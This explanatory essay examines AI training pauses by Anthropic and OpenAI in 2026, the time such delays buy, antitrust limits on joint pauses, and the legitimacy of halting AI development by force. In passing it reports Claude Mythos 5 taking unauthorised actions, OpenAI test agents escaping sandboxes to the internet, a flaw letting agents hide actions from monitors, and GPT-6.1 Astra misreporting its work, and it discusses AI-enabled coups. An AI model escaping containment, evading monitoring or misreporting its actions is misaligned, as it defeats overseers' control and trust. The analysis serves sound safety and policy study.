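| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | Security and alignment |

In October, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had held back Mythos for four months, while defending the company against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) reports that Calvin had listed nine signs that Anthropic was simply racing to superintelligence, including a compute deal worth $500 billion. Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money. One was turning away companies under Chinese control, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026).

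The most important decision was about Mythos. Anthropic had a Mythos-class model by February but gave it only to a few partners, who used it to strengthen their defences against hacking. The public got access in June. According to 凤凰网, the delay probably used up a considerable part of Anthropic's lead of several months.

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, Bau (2026) thought it felt like theatre because OpenAI had nothing at stake. Futurism was similarly sceptical of Anthropic, which it said had "made a show" of not releasing Mythos. But much more was at stake with Mythos. Mowshowitz, in *AI #163*, wrote that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that releasing it then would probably have "broken the internet". Anthropic could also afford to wait, since its annual recurring revenue had reached $30 billion by April, up from $9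 billion at the start of the year.

By delaying the release of Mythos, Anthropic gave up a lead in products rather than in capability, as with any delayed release. The delay gave software companies time to repair their systems, but it did not necessarily slow the arrival of more dangerous AI.

OpenAI's August pause affected research. It covered reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company saying that its new security standards had caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research". The extra monitoring alone increased the compute needed for the monitored work by an estimated 20 percent. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also moved resources to safety. But the company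 restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later.

Anthropic's summer pause became public about two weeks after OpenAI's. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), the pause followed two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5.

OpenAI's September pause was broader than the August one, but it has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened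 its network restrictions. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new arrangement as "an offline world" for its models.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was less clearly a sacrifice. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described the decision as normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. A company unconcerned about catastrophic risk might also decline to sell a product that misreports what it has done. OpenAI also planned to train the same base model further, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months.

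Anthropic's November delay comes closest to deliberately giving up a lead, because Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. The company wants to protect its model weights better and improve alignment before it starts the run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, including some senior technical leaders. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

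Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving future models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as an experiment and a small first step towards the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

### How much time these steps buy

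The AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that 14 days is a bigger concession than six weeks, despite being shorter. Lifland's estimate that the six-week delay would gain two to three days is the median from this modelling. For the waiting rules, he gives separate estimates for two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and so fully automates AI research, and an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

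| Waiting rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay achieves little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Its staff can still look for better methods, run smaller experiments and improve existing models. The company loses only whatever extra speed the new model would have given its research during the delay.

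A simple formula, which is much cruder than the project's model, shows how small that loss can be. Suppose a new model would make research k times as fast, and the company gets to use it d days late but otherwise carries on as before. The delay then sets the company back by

d × (1 − 1/k)

days. If the new model would make research 6 percent faster, a delay of 42 days costs about 2.4 days. The 6 percent is invented, but it gives a result in Lifland's range. Some of even this small loss may come back, because the late run can use better methods and more chips than an earlier one could.

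A waiting rule applies to every new model, so the delays add up. If each model doubled the speed of research, every 14-day wait would set research back seven days, and four generations of models would set it back four weeks. The rule therefore causes the most delay when AI is speeding up research the most. It probably delays the second milestone more than the first because more generations of models come before the second.

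The formula also suggests that a short, broad pause can delay danger more than a long, narrow one. If a company stops everything, it loses all d days. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was about a quarter as long as Anthropic's November delay but stopped much more of the company's work, so it might have set OpenAI back by several days of progress.

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The estimate for the longer rule assumes it takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The 14-day estimate assumes the rule stays in place throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Real rules may cover less, since Anthropic's applies only to models that advance the frontier and Amodei's proposed law would apply only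 to those with significantly greater capabilities. A company might therefore avoid waiting by making many small upgrades.

If only one company follows such a rule, the most it can delay the first system that automates AI research is the length of its lead, no matter how long it waits.

### Whether rivals followed

Other companies have been quickest to match the steps that don't slow their research. When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei says Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Anthropic endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as a company, and thezvi lists Google DeepMind's chief strategy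 officer among the signers.

No developer seems to have responded to a rival's delay by delaying too. Anthropic's summer pause came soon after OpenAI's, but each company was responding to its own models' behaviour. During OpenAI's September pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, with access restricted at first. These releases are weak evidence of bad faith, because they resulted from months of work and Anthropic's came before OpenAI had made its pause public. But they show that one developer's pause has little effect on what customers can buy from the others.

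Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic reciprocate after OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra by delaying the release of its own next large models until about the end of the year, unless a competitor caught up. Anthropic was ahead with Opus 5.5, so it would have given up little by waiting while its lead lasted. The delay Anthropic announced two months later applied to training, not releases. OpenAI published its own proposals for common limits at about the same time but did not offer a matching delay.

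Amodei thinks good practices spread through competition, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

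The mechanism seems much better suited to hiring evaluators than to delaying training. A company can hire evaluators to attract recruits without falling behind, but it may lose customers if it stops training for three months. Amodei also admits that Anthropic does more to improve other companies' practices when it leads, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that this encourages the others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

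Altman's offers to slow down have depended on what others do. On 11 September, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), he told employees that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies. When Florida's attorney general later asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT, OpenAI said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some work without waiting for anyone, which suggests that their position is less stark than the prisoner's dilemma Axios describes. But those pauses were all short enough to fit within a lead of a few months.

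### Investors

Investors have not yet punished a delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent to $106.45 on the day it announced the postponement, WPXI reports. The company had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, so the price may have moved for other reasons. Investors may also have welcomed the extra security or concluded that a six-week delay would make little difference to profits. Lifland's model suggests it will also make little difference to capabilities.

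A year-long halt would be a harder test. A company that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing needs its revenue to keep growing, and it would still have to pay for the chips while they were idle. It could use them to serve existing models, but customers might leave for better models. OpenAI has shown some willingness to put off raising money. It said in September that it would not go public this year while it continued its safety work.

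### Competition law

US law generally lets a company slow down on its own, but it prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise not to release better products looks like one. A safety motive may not protect such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work, but the court would not accept harm from competition itself as a defence.

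A pause agreement might still survive an antitrust challenge, since courts usually weigh the benefits of joint technical standards against the harm to competition. But a company's lawyers can't be sure of that in advance. Companies take less legal risk when they jointly ask the government for a law and then obey it. Mowshowitz says there is no antitrust issue if companies agree to do something in response to a law or lawsuit, which is a little too broad, because a law that requires safety tests would not automatically permit a private deal about release dates.

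Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, and the pauses of 2026 support his claim. But the law does make it harder for rivals to reciprocate. Mowshowitz advised Anthropic to hold back its models without announcing it or committing to it, because of the legal concerns. A rival may not notice such a pause, or may mistake it for a technical problem, and so has little reason to pause too.

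### Confirming that a pause is real

Outsiders have had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of their pauses. In August OpenAI would not say when its slowdown had begun or when it would end, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. In September it announced its pause within days, but it did not disclose the restart until 23 October, 22 days later. A rival that had paused in solidarity and was waiting for OpenAI to announce its restart would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

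Outsiders also had limited ability to check whether the new safeguards worked. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

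OpenAI, too, complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow comparable standards, and says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". As a partial remedy, it has begun to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If all developers did this honestly, a sudden jump in capability would be easier to see. But if a company's published figures stopped improving, it could have paused, had a failed training run, or left out its best model.

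Nobody outside Anthropic can tell when the run would have started without the six-week delay. A company that was short of chips or behind schedule could describe an ordinary postponement as a safety measure. Evaluators with an employee's access could compare the announcement with the original plan and check how the chips were used during the delay. Rivals would benefit from those checks only if the company let the evaluators publish what they found.

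## Who has the right to halt AI development

Whether a halt is legitimate depends largely on what whoever leads in AI imposes on people who haven't agreed to it. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop training its most capable models for 11 days in September. If it had instead used those models to disable Anthropic's data centres, it might have slowed AI down more, but hardly anyone would have thought it had the right to do so.

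### From restraint to force

| What the leader does | What others lose | What the leader should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Stops its own work | Products they hoped to buy | A sensible reason, mainly to its investors and customers |
| Withholds a finished product | The use of something that exists | That releasing it would be dangerous |
| Persuades others to stop | Nothing, if the evidence is honest | That the evidence is true |
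| Denies rivals chips or models | Progress they would otherwise have made | That the danger is serious and milder steps won't do |
| Sabotages rivals' projects | Property, and trust in their own systems | That the danger is grave and it couldn't act openly |
| Uses force | Property, control of their territory, perhaps lives | That the danger is grave and close, and nothing else would work |

Further down the table, the people affected generally have less chance to refuse, and mistakes are harder to undo. A company that stops training because of a false alarm can start again the next day, and its own investors bear most of the cost, but a government that bombs a data centre by mistake can't undo the deaths it caused.

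The table's order is only approximate. An AI that manipulated officials into a halt would be persuading them, but it would belong near the bottom because the officials couldn't choose freely. Denying chips is fairly mild when a country declines to sell its own, and harsher when it pressures other countries to do the same.

An agreed pause has no separate row because the parties consent to it, but they may impose it on others. For countries that never signed, MIRI's draft agreement could belong in the bottom row, since it would allow strikes on them too.

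### The case for acting without consent

People who would halt AI without everyone's consent argue that the danger threatens all of humanity and that no existing authority can act within a lead of a few months. Similarly, a person may, without asking, break down a neighbour's door to put out a fire that endangers the whole street, because the fire brigade may arrive too late.

They can add that AI developers never asked for consent either. If a company runs a system with a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, and almost no one agreed to the risk. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, compares three kinds of product. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, he would normally leave the decision to them and the company. Cigarette smoke also harms bystanders, so cities or countries can make rules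 about it. Superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the world, so he considers it a matter for treaties.

This is a strong answer to the objection that a halt violates developers' freedom, since freedom doesn't normally include gambling with strangers' lives. But it justifies only that someone stop the developers, and the leader need not be the one to do it. The argument also applies to the leader's own AI. If a company ran a system as risky as the one Yudkowsky said he would accept for a pivotal act, it would be gambling with more than a billion lives, which is what it accuses its rivals of doing.

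The claim that no authority can act in time also needs checking, because the leader can make it true by keeping its evidence secret until the last month, which leaves governments too little time to respond.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom made a more general argument for drastic powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in 2019, seven years before his model of delay. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A tiny share of people willing to use one would be enough to ruin hundreds of cities.

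The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that are highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
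- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a disaster well short of extinction would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger policing or global government.

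He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, he sees only limited promise in slowing dangerous research or changing people's motives. General protection would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance, though one of the two would be enough against some particular dangers.

In a note, Bostrom mentions the race to superintelligence, whose leader may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and giving up its lead to a developer who takes greater risks. The danger comes from the incentives of a few powerful actors, so what is missing is mainly global governance. He thinks more domestic surveillance could even make such cases worse by strengthening states that are in conflict with each other.

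This would make a halt on AI easier, because governments could watch a few thousand large buildings instead of billions of people. But this may not last. If algorithms keep improving at the rate MIRI assumes, home computers would reach the limits of its draft agreement within about four and a half years. Dangerous AI would then resemble the easy bomb, and stopping it might take surveillance of everyone.

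Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which each person wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP.

He concedes that powers like these could protect a despotic regime from rebellion, or let an intolerant majority force its views on everyone. A world government could become a "single point of failure", because if it came under a bad ideology, it might never allow experiments with anything better. Even a surveillance system that governments built for emergencies and left switched off would create the risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests designing it to require approval from several independent parties before it is used.

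Bostrom's argument gives one reason to create stronger powers, but it doesn't settle whether the world should create them. The reason becomes stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. It supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes and the power to solve coordination problems where failure would mean devastation. A ban on superintelligence might fall under the second power, but it would fall under the first only if most people came to oppose superintelligence strongly. Bostrom doesn't insist on consent, though. For this argument, a superpower that could impose safety on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

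Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work. Bostrom points out that both sides in the Cold War accepted the danger of nuclear war, and that getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than $10 trillion. Yet decades of effort led to only limited disarmament. This supports MIRI's proposal to build an "off switch" before deciding whether to use it, but the switch would carry the same risk of abuse as an idle surveillance system.

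In a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that extreme cases make bad law. He also hasn't seen data showing that guns, germs or hacking are making small groups steadily more destructive. The lack of such data is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet. His point about law is more worrying, because a government could also use powers created for an extreme case in ordinary ones.

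### The unilateralist's curse

An honest, careful leader can also be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that such mistakes become more dangerous when several actors could each act alone.

Suppose five actors could each halt AI by force, the halt would in fact do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it necessary. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. So the chance that somebody acts wrongly is 41 percent. In general, with N actors and an error rate of p, it is

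1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With ten actors, the risk would be 65 percent. With five, it would fall back to 10 percent only if each actor had an error rate of about 2 percent. Even if every actor has good motives, the one who most overestimates the benefits is the one who acts, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

The errors may not be independent. If all five rely on the same mistaken report, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a wrongful halt will be closer to 10 percent. In that case, though, consulting each other won't help much.

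The danger from building AI also grows with the number of projects. The curse is therefore as much an argument for restraining developers as for restraining those who want to stop them.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a step that everyone needs. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of the UN Security Council, whose five permanent members each have a veto. If a halt were necessary and each member independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly opposing it, there would be a 41 percent chance of a veto.

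They propose three remedies:

- **Deliberation.** The actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts.
- **Correcting for the curse.** Each asks what it should believe if everyone else has decided against acting, and demands a larger expected benefit. In one version of their model, two actors should each act only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation.
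- **Deference.** Each keeps its own opinion but leaves the decision to a law, an institution or a vote.

In the example, a majority vote would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong. Bostrom and colleagues cite a case in which scientists did defer to a group. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the pause held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975. But the pause lasted only months, and the scientists weren't asking a rival power to give up a weapon.

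Any vote on AI requires deciding who can vote. If only those able to impose a halt can vote, the voters might be two governments and a few companies. Countries that had avoided building powerful AI because they thought it unwise would then have no say. The paper discusses this problem and the moral case for including everyone affected, but it doesn't settle who should vote.

A leading project that plans a secret attack on its rivals cannot deliberate with them first, because consulting them would warn them. It could still correct for the unilateralist's curse or imagine how others would vote, but it would be deciding a matter in which it has a stake.

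One objection to deference is that lone dissenters are sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favoured the leak. Ellsberg's example also supports publishing evidence of danger more than it supports attacking a data centre, because a whistleblower lets the public decide what to do next.

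### Who holds power afterwards

Even a halt that was right could leave the wrong people in charge. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country. Coups have always needed human supporters, and soldiers or officials who refuse illegal orders can stop one. AI could remove that check in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone.
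- A developer could build in secret loyalties, which its systems then pass on to their successors and to military robots.
- A few people could gain exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion.

An AI able to enforce a halt would need many of the skills on the last of these lists. Enforcing the halt would also remove the competitors who might have resisted its operators. Forethought warns that a leader could use a temporary advantage to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its rivals or sabotage them. People also propose such lobbying and sabotage for the sake of safety, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether a leader was trying to delay dangerous AI or secure its own power. The leader's aim might also change along the way.

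This danger exists even without misalignment, because a perfectly obedient AI would obey someone planning a coup. It can also arise without force. If a company withholds a powerful model from everyone else, its executives may end up with capabilities that nobody outside the company can match or even measure.

Forethought recommends that developers share capabilities with several independent groups, audit models for secret loyalties, and protect their systems even against their own executives. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and governments should avoid putting all development in one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. Some of these measures conflict with a halt, because sharing a dangerous model with more people gives spies more chances to steal it. But restricting access also increases the power of the few people who have it.

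A halt would be less dangerous in this respect if it also applied to the enforcer. A government that closed every advanced AI project, including its own, would gain much less than one that closed only its rivals' projects. The first government would still have whatever AI it used for enforcement, so someone would have to monitor that AI too.

### The law on preventive force

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force against a threat to the peace, and a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

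Many lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837 because it was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that such an act required an instant, overwhelming need that left no time to deliberate. Striking at a danger that may develop later is preventive force, which most lawyers consider illegal without the Council's approval. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General advised states with good arguments for preventive action to put them to the Council.

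Training a dangerous AI fits the rules on self-defence badly, because it isn't an armed attack and the developer usually doesn't intend to hurt anyone. The philosopher Michael Walzer would let a state strike first at an enemy that clearly intends harm and is actively preparing it, if waiting would greatly increase the danger. Waiting might greatly increase the danger from a reckless AI developer, but recklessness isn't a clear intent to harm.

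Imminence is also hard to judge. By the time an AI is visibly about to do something catastrophic, it may be too late to stop it. Some lawyers would therefore ask whether a government has reached its last chance to act, rather than how soon the harm will come. That test suits AI better, but a government can always claim to have met it.

The largest difficulty is the wide disagreement about the probability of extinction. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because the risk depends on three open questions. A government might answer that even a small chance of extinction justifies a strike on a data centre. Suppose a strike has a 2 percent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people, which is 20 million deaths on average. Suppose also that the data centre, if left alone, has a chance p of causing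 8 billion deaths. If the strike has a 50 percent chance of preventing this, it saves more lives on average than it takes when p is above 0.5 percent. If it has only a 5 percent chance, because another data centre would soon do the same work, p has to be above 5 percent.

These figures are invented, but they show how easily an extreme danger can seem to justify war, and that whether the strike would work matters as much as how likely the danger is. A government that does this calculation alone chooses all the numbers itself. In 2003 the US and its allies invaded Iraq partly because of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Whether an AI can take over the world is much harder to establish than whether a country has chemical weapons, which is a strong reason to let others examine the evidence before anyone uses force.

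### Yudkowsky's proposal to strike data centres

In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. He wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if its owner had nuclear weapons and might retaliate. Some critics took this as a call for violence by individuals, or for nuclear attacks.

Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant action by states, with conventional weapons, to protect a ban that was already working. He thinks attacks by individuals would frighten people without stopping anything, since other companies would buy the chips and other researchers would continue the work. In his view, shutting down 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of the victims.

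He distinguishes lawful from unlawful force by whether people can predict and avoid it. Someone who knows the tax law can pay and stay out of prison. In his example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. The US and China tell North Korea that they are terrified and will destroy the site unless it shuts down. He wants the warning to be blunt because wars have started when one side misunderstood what the other would fight over.

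This makes his proposal much easier to defend than a surprise attack. It also counts against the pivotal act he once gave as an example, because if an AI suddenly melted every GPU, the owners would have had no rule to obey and no way to avoid the loss.

But people can also predict and avoid the penalties of an unjust law, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A country that signs a treaty can accept inspections and penalties in advance, but a country that doesn't sign hasn't agreed to them. Yudkowsky has conceded that striking such a country would be extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The Security Council unanimously condemned that attack as a violation of the UN Charter, so it is a poor legal precedent. The Charter also forbids threats of force, so even the warning to North Korea might be illegal.

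The UN Security Council could make a strike to halt AI development legal by authorising it. But it is unlikely to authorise one against the US or China, since either could veto the resolution. These two countries are the most likely to build superintelligence, so legal force would be available mainly against countries less likely to build it.

### Conditions for a legitimate halt

These arguments suggest that a legitimate halt needs public authorisation, published evidence and outside oversight. For example, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes an international body to monitor AI development and enforce bans. Plans such as Plan A include time limits and shared benefits mainly to make a deal attractive, but these terms also affect legitimacy. A time limit makes it harder for an emergency power to become permanent, and sharing the benefits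 helps compensate those who had to stop.

| Condition | A secret pivotal act by one company | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Public authorisation | None, because asking would warn rivals | From the governments that sign, but not from those outside |
| Published evidence | None before the act | Governments could debate it before signing, though some evidence of cheating would stay secret |
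| Limits in time | Whatever the company decides | No end date, but a review every three years |
| Shared benefits | Whatever the company decides | People keep existing AI, and research on narrow uses continues |
| Outside oversight | Nobody strong enough to provide it | A technical body inspects, but the US and China can each block an inspection at home |

The company could try to meet the conditions afterwards by publishing its evidence and handing its AI to an international body. But everyone else would have to rely on a promise that nobody could enforce at that point. A government that acted with its legislature's approval would be better authorised, but only by its own citizens.

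MIRI's agreement is much better than the alternatives, but two governments would still make the main decisions for everyone. Other countries would bear the burdens of the halt and face force if they refused, so they have a good claim to seats on the Executive Council.

The halt could also expire unless its members renewed it, which would guard against a permanent emergency, but then either the US or China could end it. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing at each three-year renewal, the halt would have a 15 percent chance of lasting 30 years, which would take nine renewals. With five members and majority voting, the chance would be about 93 percent, but the US and China would have to accept that the other members could outvote them.
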